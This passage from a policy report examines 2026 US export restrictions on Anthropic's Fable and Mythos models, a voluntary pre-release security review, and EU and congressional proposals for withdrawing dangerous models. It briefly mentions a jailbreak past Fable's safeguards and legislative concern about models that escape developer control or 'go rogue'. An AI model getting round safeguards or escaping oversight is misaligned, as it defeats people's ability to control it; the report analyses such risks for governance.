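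Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who now works at an AI security start-up, organised an open letter against the order. Nearly 150 security leaders signed it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Stamos told Hendrix (2026), in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, that Amazon did not claim to have got Fable to search a huge program for hours and write complete chains of exploits, as Mythos can. Amazon had got past a protection that, he said, other models don't have.

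Anthropic has a stake in these results, but they are specific, and the government has published nothing to support its claim about full hacking abilities. Anthropic and Stamos have the better case on the weakness itself.

The government's stronger argument is that a worse jailbreak might have followed. A jailbreak that defeated all of Fable's safeguards would have opened Mythos's abilities to the public, and Anthropic thought someone would probably find one eventually. An official who saw a smaller one within days of the release had some reason to worry. This argument supports pausing Fable, but it does not explain why Lutnick also restricted Mythos 5, whose users already had those abilities without a jailbreak.

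Officials also disagreed about what would end the order. Sacks wanted Anthropic to fix the problem so that Fable could return. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), another official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within weeks. Anthropic could not have met that condition by improving a classifier.

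Stamos compared the order to grounding an aircraft. When the Federal Aviation Administration grounds a Boeing plane, Boeing knows which rule applies and what it must do to get the plane flying again. Anthropic had no written standard to meet. This criticism holds even if the weakness was as serious as officials feared.

### The suspicion of retaliation

The order came while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court, and some observers saw it as further punishment. Hegseth encouraged that view by writing that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to expel the company. The government issued no such order for GPT-5.5, although Anthropic and the security experts said it could find the same flaws. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) cites an Axios report that the administration regarded Katie Moussouris, the outside expert Anthropic had asked to review Amazon's findings, as a "radical Democrat".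 An expert's politics do not affect whether a safeguard works. Judge Lin later found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic earlier in the year, but her ruling did not concern the export order.

There is also good evidence against the suspicion. The warning came from Amazon, which had invested in Anthropic and had little reason to want Fable withdrawn. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. An administration official said that no other model on the market exceeded Mythos's level and any future model that did would have to go through the government before release. Anthropic was also not the only developer to face pressure, since OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request two weeks after the order.

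Anthropic had also spent two months warning people about Mythos. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, who argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it. Commerce lifted the order after 18 days. An administration that mainly wanted to hurt Anthropic, which was preparing to go public, could have drawn out the talks much longer.

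Officials most likely issued the order because they genuinely feared the model and already distrusted the company. Their distrust may explain the 90-minute deadline and the lack of detail better than it explains their initial concern.

### Whether using a model remotely is an export

Someone in Toronto who asks Fable a question receives an answer but not the model's weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS concluded that remote use of cloud software, a comparable service, is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members doubted existing law covered it.

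The deemed-export rule has a similar problem. Under the definition in *§ 734.15*, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, technology or source code is "released" only when a foreign person inspects something that reveals it or receives it in speech or writing. The Canadian programmer in Chicago sees Fable's answers but not its weights, design or source code. BIS stated in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release, according to Harvard Law Review.

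The government could reply that some of the models' answers are themselves "technology", which the regulations define as information needed to develop, produce or use certain items. Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers some answers. Instructions for building a controlled hacking tool might qualify, but a page of code for a hospital rota would not. A ban on answers that qualify would be easier to defend than Lutnick's ban on all use by foreigners.

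The government could also point to distillation, which can pass on some of a model's abilities without the weights. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Harvard Law Review finds it hard to see why the possibility of distillation should count if the possibility of such reconstruction does not.

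The order had a stronger legal basis for covering Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the weights, because the weights probably count as technology. Its worldwide scope is harder to justify, since the military-intelligence regulation covers a short list of countries. Mayer Brown calls the worldwide requirement unprecedented, but accepts that public evidence of the models' hacking abilities gives some support to the fear that foreign intelligence services could misuse them.

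Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable and had employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). No ruling in the case is known. Commerce withdrew the order a week after the suit was filed, so the court may never have to decide whether access to a model is an export.

### What the episode settled

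Commerce took Fable off the market without having to win that argument. Anthropic thought the order disproportionate but obeyed it within hours, because refusing would have risked prosecution. Stamos doubted that the company wanted another legal fight just before selling shares. Another developer would probably obey too, so Commerce could use such a letter again even if a court might later reject its reading of the law.

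Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in statute that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

Customers abroad learned that the US government could cut off their access without notice. Al Carns, a British MP, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the United Kingdom were using Fable when they lost access. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and argued that the European Union needed its own AI.

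The damage was limited because Fable had been available for only three days. Stamos thought systems would have failed worldwide if Opus 4.8 had disappeared instead, because most companies have no tested backup. He expected companies, especially outside the United States, to keep an open-weight model in reserve.

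## Government review of new models before release

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which offers developers a voluntary government review of their most capable models before any outside customer gets them. Later that month, OpenAI held back a model at the government's request. In August, officials finished detailed rules for the reviews but did not publish them. Critics call the result "de facto licensing", meaning that developers in practice need the government's consent to release a model even though no statute requires it.

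### What the order provides

Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs several agencies to use a "classified benchmarking process" to develop a test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and to set the score that counts as dangerous. A model that reaches that score becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the government's civilian cyber-defence agency, among others. The test measures only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered on that ground alone.

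The order also told officials to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under agreed confidentiality and security terms. It can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", the organisations that get the model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

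The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, and the order sets no limit on how long the public must wait after that. If a developer plans to give its partners a model on 1 October, the government could have it from 1 September. If the partners then had a three-week head start, the public would get the model on 22 October, more than seven weeks after the government.

Another sentence bars reading this part of the order as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security points out that to create one, Trump would have needed either an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new law from Congress. But the sentence limits only the section on frontier models, and the order leaves agencies' other legal powers intact. The Commerce Department could therefore restrict Fable under export law ten days later without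 formally contradicting the order.

The order gives developers no enforceable rights, so a developer cannot rely on it in court to dispute the NSA director's decision that a model is covered. Tillipman notes that the director's decision does not depend on a request from the developer, so the NSA could designate a model whose developer never volunteered it.

An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days. The White House invited technology executives to a signing ceremony but cancelled it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks and other technology leaders phoned to object. Some feared that a voluntary review would become a licensing requirement. Trump signed the 30-day version twelve days later.

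### Earlier testing at the Commerce Department

The government had already been testing unreleased models for about two years. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the body that became CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, giving it access to major new models before and after release. Axios reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements on 5 May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tillipman, and Commerce presented it as the industry's main point of contact for testing.

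These agreements were public, but most of the test results were not. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the original agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing or include every frontier developer.

Under the June order, CAISI lost its central role in the process. Its parent agency is consulted on the benchmark, but the NSA decides which models are covered. CAISI continued testing, but about a week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told it to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect.

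The NSA is a good candidate for the cyber part of the review because it knows which attacks foreign governments are attempting, and much of that knowledge is classified. It has less experience running a standard that companies and their customers need to understand. Tillipman proposes that the NSA supply the classified threat information, CAISI publish the general method, and independent assessors do much of the testing.

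### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

Before the framework existed, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Axios' source said officials made the request because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities and they wanted to be sure of its safeguards. Lutnick discussed the model with OpenAI's Altman on 24 June and wanted every relevant part of the government to test and approve it.

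OpenAI's own tests were less alarming. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of three models in the series, found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the components of an attack, but did not assemble a complete, working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore judged that Sol did not reach the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) also describes Sol as competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of exploit-writing while producing about a third as much text. That comparison makes the government's description of the model fair, even though OpenAI's rules did not require the strictest treatment.

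The preview began on 26 June. About 20 organisations got access, and OpenAI did not name them, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The Stack cites a Bloomberg report that 20 partners received the models through Amazon's cloud.

Accounts differ on who chose the partners. OpenAI announced that it had "shared" their participation with the government, which could mean only that it sent officials a list. But Altman told his staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report by The Information cited in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026). If Altman's description was accurate, a company that wanted GPT-5.6 in June needed approval from an official it had probably never dealt with.

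OpenAI complied but objected in public. It wrote that this kind of access process should not "become the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It accepted the limits as the quickest route to a general release and wanted a repeatable process for future models. OpenAI also gave its own reason for a phased release, that tests cannot capture every way people might use a model. But Altman posted that the company had been planning an "open access launch", so the government's request clearly changed OpenAI's release plan.

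CAISI tested the models over the next two weeks, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. A White House official rejected the phrase: "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that companies alone decided the timing and scope of releases and that any testing was voluntary.

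OpenAI said it had received a green light from the government's leadership, according to Smillie (2026) in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*. GPT-5.6 went on general release on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said the company had made "many changes" during its talks with Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others, but did not list them, so outsiders cannot judge whether the delay made the model safer. Altman approved of government testing as long as it was "understandable, fair and quick", and expected the next review to go more smoothly.

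### Gold Eagle and the partner lists

The June order also directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. The clearinghouse was meant to check findings, help distribute fixes and coordinate scanning, since several companies might otherwise scan the same program without knowing it. The White House launched it in mid-July as Gold Eagle.

CNBC then reported that Gold Eagle would have a much larger role, with officials approving which organisations could join the launch of a new model, including the partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. Quartz (2026) attributes this claim to one person familiar with the matter. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites two people for the wider claim that the government was dictating access.

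The White House denied that it provided "approvals for AI releases" and repeated that companies decided the timing and scope of their launches. This does not quite contradict the report, because a company can choose when to release a model and still need approval for the partners on its list. The official may have meant "scope" to include partners, but did not mention them.

CNBC's account is plausible because, in June, Lutnick had approved roughly 100 organisations for Mythos 5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 to a list that officials had at least seen. But the order gives the clearinghouse no role in choosing a model's users. It mentions partner selection separately, as something developers may do with the government. If Gold Eagle did get a veto over partner lists, someone in the administration gave it that power without publishing a rule.

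Such a veto could apply only to fairly short lists of users. OpenAI wanted thousands of people in its cybersecurity programme, and officials could hardly have vetted each of them. They could more easily approve the first 20 or 100 organisations to receive a new model, which benefit most from early access.

### The framework that companies reviewed in August

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. On 4 August officials went over the framework with a larger group of companies at the White House. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller firms attended, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. A source told Nolan (2026), in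 *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework itself. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that only companies taking part in the process would get the details. Everyone else has had to rely on leaks. The order classifies the cyber benchmark but not the framework, though an official told Axios that the White House would not necessarily share the framework with the public just because it was unclassified.

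People briefed on the meetings told Axios that the framework defines a covered model as closed-source, state-of-the-art and a risk to national security. It does not clearly define the last two terms. A developer whose model came second on most tests would have to ask whether it counted as state-of-the-art. The definition also does not quite match the order, which bases coverage on a measured level of hacking ability.

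Closed-source here means that the developer keeps the weights private. Three people familiar with the policy told POLITICO that open-weight models were exempt (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). According to Axios, the framework expressly avoids restricting open models after their developers release them.

The exemption is odd from a safety point of view because review before release matters more for open-weight models. A developer can withdraw a hosted model after launch, as Anthropic did with Fable, but not an open-weight one. One reason for exempting open-weight models is that, according to POLITICO, they still lag behind the best American models. Another is that US officials worry most about open-weight models from Chinese developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which would be unlikely to submit their work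 to the NSA voluntarily.

The reported security terms are stricter. Submitted models would stay in high-security environments during the review, with detailed logs of everyone who used them. "Employees" would have limited access, which Nolan takes to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would cover the risks of internal use, which most release rules miss even though a company can use a powerful model internally for months before selling it. The review would also be a greater burden on the developer, since its engineers could not freely use the model to find bugs or build products in the meantime.

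These precautions protect both the developer and the public. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting in government systems sensitive details about unreleased models could attract hackers. A foreign spy might find it easier to break into one review facility than into several companies.

Officials encouraged companies to submit models in nearly finished form. That makes the results more relevant, because a developer can make considerable changes to a model's behaviour and safeguards late in training. But if testers find a serious problem, the company has less time to fix it before the planned launch. Various officials would conduct the review instead of a single agency, so a developer might receive conflicting requests. Sacks and another official had already disagreed in June about what Anthropic needed to do to get Fable back.

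The list of trusted partners remained just as obscure. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* says membership may be one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America and reports confusion about it outside the administration. It was also unclear whether a foreign government could qualify. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release, so an American-only list could exclude an ally that already had experience with these models.

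The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed unsettled questions, including what the framework covers, who reads it and how it affects sharing models with foreign governments.

### The releases of autumn 2026

GPT-6 Astra was the first obvious test of the new arrangement. OpenAI rated it Critical for cybersecurity, a level GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached, so the NSA's threshold very likely covered it. The company began a phased release on 3 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*).

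It is not clear whether officials reviewed Astra under the framework or asked for the phases. OpenAI announced on 7 August that Astra might be Critical and released it 27 days later, which would have left time for a nearly full-length review. But OpenAI spent that time on its own tests and safeguards, which explain the gap just as well.

The government's role in two other autumn releases, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, is also uncertain. Both companies had given officials early access before. Google let the government use an earlier model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, before its release in July, and Anthropic promised earlier access to its major models as part of the deal that lifted restrictions on Fable 5. Officials therefore probably had a chance to examine both newer models, but it is unclear whether they used the August framework or asked for changes.

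The order does not require anyone to announce a review. A hospital choosing between two new models may have no way to learn whether the government tested either of them, or whether one was released late because testers found a problem. In June the public knew about the government's role because OpenAI disclosed it while complaining about it, but a developer that is content with the process has less reason to disclose a review.

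### Whether the review amounts to licensing

Unlike a licensing system, the order does not require a company to get permission before releasing a model or penalise it for going ahead without permission. The law firm WilmerHale advised clients in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that developers kept control over when to release a model and that the government had no veto. The critics accept this reading of the order, but argue that the administration has acquired by other means the power to require permission and to penalise companies that proceed without it.

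They cite the export-control order on Anthropic's models as the penalty. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, calls the order an "implicit threat" to every later frontier model. The sequence of events supports this reading. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models off the market on 12 June. Two weeks later OpenAI, which could see from the order what might happen if it refused, accepted limits that it openly disliked.

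But this sequence does not prove that OpenAI agreed out of fear of the same treatment. Axios' source said the company had already been working with officials on GPT-5.6 when Anthropic withdrew Fable and Mythos. OpenAI had also let the government test its models since 2024, when a different president was in office. It might have accepted a short delay even if Lutnick had never written to Anthropic, though it would have been in a better position to refuse.

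Government purchasing could produce the same pressure more slowly. Tillipman argues that agencies can make the review a condition of doing business without calling it a licence. Suppose two companies bid to supply an AI system to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Both meet the technical requirements, but only one has put its model through the government's review. The department's staff cannot measure a model's hacking ability, and they don't want to be responsible for choosing one that later causes a breach, so they might give the reviewed model a better risk score. If that decided the contract, the losing company would have a strong reason to volunteer for review before its next bid.

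Agencies could later turn that advantage into a minimum requirement, as has happened with other security programmes. FedRAMP, the government's system for checking cloud services, started as White House guidance in 2011, soon became a practical requirement for selling cloud services to agencies, and was eventually written into law. A developer that never sells directly to the government could also be affected, because a contractor that builds on its model might have to pass the requirement on to the developer.

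The losing bidder could challenge the published terms of the competition, but probably not the classified benchmark behind them. An agency would also be wrong to treat review as a mark of quality, because being covered is a warning that a model is powerful and does not certify that it is safe.

So far this part of the argument is mostly a forecast. Tillipman made it in June, before the framework was complete, and identified no agency that had already made the review a condition of a contract. WilmerHale also thought the order's provisions might become part of procurement standards over time. But the incentive already exists, because the leading developers all sell to the government or want to, and they had seen the Pentagon designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk over a contract dispute.

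The administration defends the review by saying it has forced nothing on developers. Altman wrote that the June order "gets the balance right", and Anthropic called it an important step. Officials cut the proposed access period by two-thirds before Trump signed it. GPT-5.6 reached the public after 13 days of limited access, a short time compared with the months a company can spend training and testing a model. The developer also gets expert testing informed by secret intelligence about real attackers, which it could not buy elsewhere.

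The companies' praise is weaker evidence than it seems, because they helped shape the terms and supporting a voluntary scheme is a good way to avoid a compulsory one. The 30-day limit is also less firm than it sounds, because the partners' head start is added to it and Lutnick's restrictions on Anthropic had no fixed end date.

The Congressional Research Service points out that major developers might decline to participate, that the criteria might be too narrow, or that the review might be too short to find a model's dangers. If participation really is voluntary, a company in a hurry to launch a risky model could skip the review. Officials could prevent that by threatening to use export controls, but the review would then no longer be voluntary.

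The charge of de facto licensing fits the events of June and July well. OpenAI wanted to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, waited because officials asked it to, and described their answer as a green light. There is much less evidence for the period since August because neither the rules nor the reviews are public. A developer could test the White House's assurance by releasing a covered model over officials' objections, and the critics' case would be much weaker if the government did nothing. But no developer has an obvious reason to try this while Lutnick can send another private letter.

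An informal system can also be harder on a company than formal licensing. An applicant for an export licence knows which form to file and can appeal a refusal, whereas OpenAI had no published standard to meet in June. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the process an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that usually opposes AI regulation, expected the result to be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than President Biden's approach. He and the liberal Center for American Progress want very different policies, but both object to officials deciding without public rules.

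### Secrecy, favouritism and smaller developers

Some secrecy is necessary because, if the NSA published its test questions, developers could train their models to appear less capable on them, and attackers would learn which methods the agency considered most dangerous. Tillipman, a critic of the order, accepts confidential tests for this reason. But officials could publish rules on how long a review lasts, what testers must do and how a company becomes a trusted partner without revealing the tests.

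Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to withhold the framework "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that a rulebook meant to protect the public "doesn't work" if only technology companies know its contents. Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill on frontier models, wants a civilian agency to conduct the reviews, where people can see and question them. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right was calling for the framework to be published by early September.

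Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect, and under the present rules the public might not find out if it happened. The Center for American Progress gives two hypothetical examples. In one, the administration names the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but leaves out the Democratic National Committee. In the other, a president delays one company's model while clearing a rival's, perhaps a rival in which his family has invested. The centre offers no evidence that either has happened.

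Ordinary commercial favouritism seems a more immediate risk. Early access gave some Glasswing partners an advantage over their competitors, but companies that Anthropic left out could go to OpenAI. If the same officials influence both companies' lists, a firm they distrust could miss early access to every leading model and might never learn that the government had objected to it.

Smaller developers have a different complaint, which is that they cannot tell when their models will be advanced enough for the framework to cover them. Axios' sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside it, which would spare them the cost of secure storage and weeks of waiting. A start-up that is catching up with OpenAI could therefore launch faster. But while OpenAI and Anthropic have staff who meet officials regularly and commented on the draft, a start-up that was not invited to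 the White House has to plan its release without having read the rules.

The exemption for open-weight models also has both an advantage and a drawback for their developers. They avoid the delay, but Nolan reports that some of them fear customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". A hospital's purchasing department, for example, may see only that one supplier's model has been through a government process and another's has not, without knowing that review is a sign of a model's dangerous abilities. Nolan also reports that these developers were unsure whether they could submit a model if they wanted to.

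Competition from China makes any delay more damaging. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in the same week as the reports about Gold Eagle, and the model beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent test. Sacks warned, "This is how you lose the AI race," though he had defended the export order against Anthropic a month earlier.

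## Laws and bills on withholding or withdrawing a model

A European Union statute lets a public authority seek to have a frontier model taken off the market. The United States has no equivalent. Three American states have passed laws on publishing and following safety rules, but the California and New York laws give no official the power to stop a release. Members of Congress proposed such a power in several bills during the second half of 2026, but none had become law by early December.

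### The European Commission's power to recall a model

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a chapter on general-purpose models. The chapter's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce any risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

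Article 93 lets the European Commission request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it where this is "necessary and appropriate", a phrase the Act does not define. The Commission would normally gather evidence first. It can demand documents, and if these are not enough, its AI Office can test the model after consulting a board of member states' representatives. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by sending the AI Office a formal warning.

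The Commission can also open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. The Commission could also request a recall without a dialogue. It must normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond before acting, but can skip this in urgent cases.

A developer that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission cannot switch off a model itself, so its power depends on the developer wanting to avoid the fine and keep doing business in Europe. A recall would have little effect on copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

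The duties on developers began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the European market before August 2025. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus, mainly to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems. The proposal did not change the recall power or the fines for general-purpose models.

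### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report when they release a new model and notify the state of serious safety incidents within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

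New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature first passed, in June 2025, would also have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban. Illinois has since passed a frontier law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around this approach.

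SB 53 requires developers to follow their published frameworks, but it gives no official the power to block a release. Suppose a developer's framework promises to hold back any model that can break into well-defended networks without human help. If the developer releases such a model anyway, California can seek a penalty for the broken promise. The developer could avoid breaking its framework by promising less in the first place, or by rewriting the framework before the release, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

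California may go further. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the state unveiled proposals that include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies.

### The bills before Congress

Four federal bills and a draft from Anthropic would each give the government a way to stop a model.

| Proposal | Who decides | Grounds for stopping a model |
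|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | No approval, no release |
| SAFE AI Act | Secretary of Commerce | Unacceptable danger |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Certain emergencies |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk, with the same casualty and damage figures as the FRONTIER Act |

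Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with two more members from each party, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026). The July text, *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), limits the emergency power to risks from a single incident in which a model helps to make a weapon, escapes its developer's control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight. It excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so the Secretary could not use the power against a lawful military use of a model.

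The Secretary can start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgment and without a technical assessment. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip both if the danger is too imminent. The order lasts at most 45 days, and the Secretary cannot issue a second one on the same facts.

The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary must disclose the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. But the Secretary appoints the hearing officer, so the department would be judging its own order.

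A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times but must make a new written finding each time. The developer can challenge the order only once it is final, in the federal district court in Washington, which can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years.

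The Secretary could order a restriction that applies only to particular categories of people or particular uses of a model. The order must state what would end the restriction. Anthropic never received that information in writing when the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in June.

The July text also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any restriction imposed for that reason in any other way. The text would not necessarily prevent another order like the one in June, because Lutnick based that order on the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, which a future Secretary could call a different reason.

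In November Trahan released a revised version of the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte has not joined. It covers risks from AI that improves itself and lets states pass stronger laws, whereas the July text would have overridden state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revision with the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three bills would let the government block dangerous models, but the paper describes the revised FRONTIER Act as the least prescriptive because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

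Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalising the Trump administration's current approach. The bill would at least replace unpublished rules with a statute, but it would also reverse the burden of proof in the FRONTIER Act, under which a model stays on sale unless the Secretary finds a danger. CSIS notes that OpenAI once advocated licences for powerful models.

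Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Under the bill, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, used them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, could require developers to limit how fast their models improve. Developers would be liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions.

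The sponsors promise "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and they also promise due process. The emergency power would start almost at once, but most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed it in March 2027, developers would not face most of the new rules until September 2028. The comparison by Hashim and colleagues does not cover how long a blocking order would last under this bill or Schiff's, or how a developer could appeal.

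The AI Kill Switch Act is narrower. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, unveiled it in July with Republican support, after an unreleased OpenAI model breached Hugging Face. The bill would require AI companies to be able to shut down their models and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reports that the government could also restrict a risky model without shutting it down. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, report that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has said he supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

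Any of these bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Democrats take control of Congress that month, which may help Trahan and Schiff, but any bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft of an AI safety bill on 16 October. The draft would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The FRONTIER Act also covers help with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

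The larger difference is that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block anything. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the department would need its own detailed case, separate from any evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. It would also have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

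Calvin's criticism is fair, but a court would be unlikely to overlook that harm, because the department would have to prove an imminent risk to win. His more serious objection is to the draft's provision that would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. He thinks it would make a dangerous model harder to block than it is now.

Critics also objected to the testing rules in Anthropic's draft. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, but they would need no licence and could certify themselves. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits". The department could not set standards for evaluators or models, so stricter rules would need another act of Congress. Under the FRONTIER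 Act, developers would also hire their evaluators, but the department would license the evaluators and could revoke their licences.

Hashim says the draft has good provisions on company security and on AI that automates AI research, but he reads the rest as the work of a company "targeted by a capricious executive branch". That seems right, and the company's fear is reasonable, since Lutnick gave no evidence in June for restricting Fable and a judge would have demanded some. But the draft's protections against reckless officials would also slow down careful ones. The FRONTIER Act's hearings and deadlines offer developers some of the same protection without the delay.

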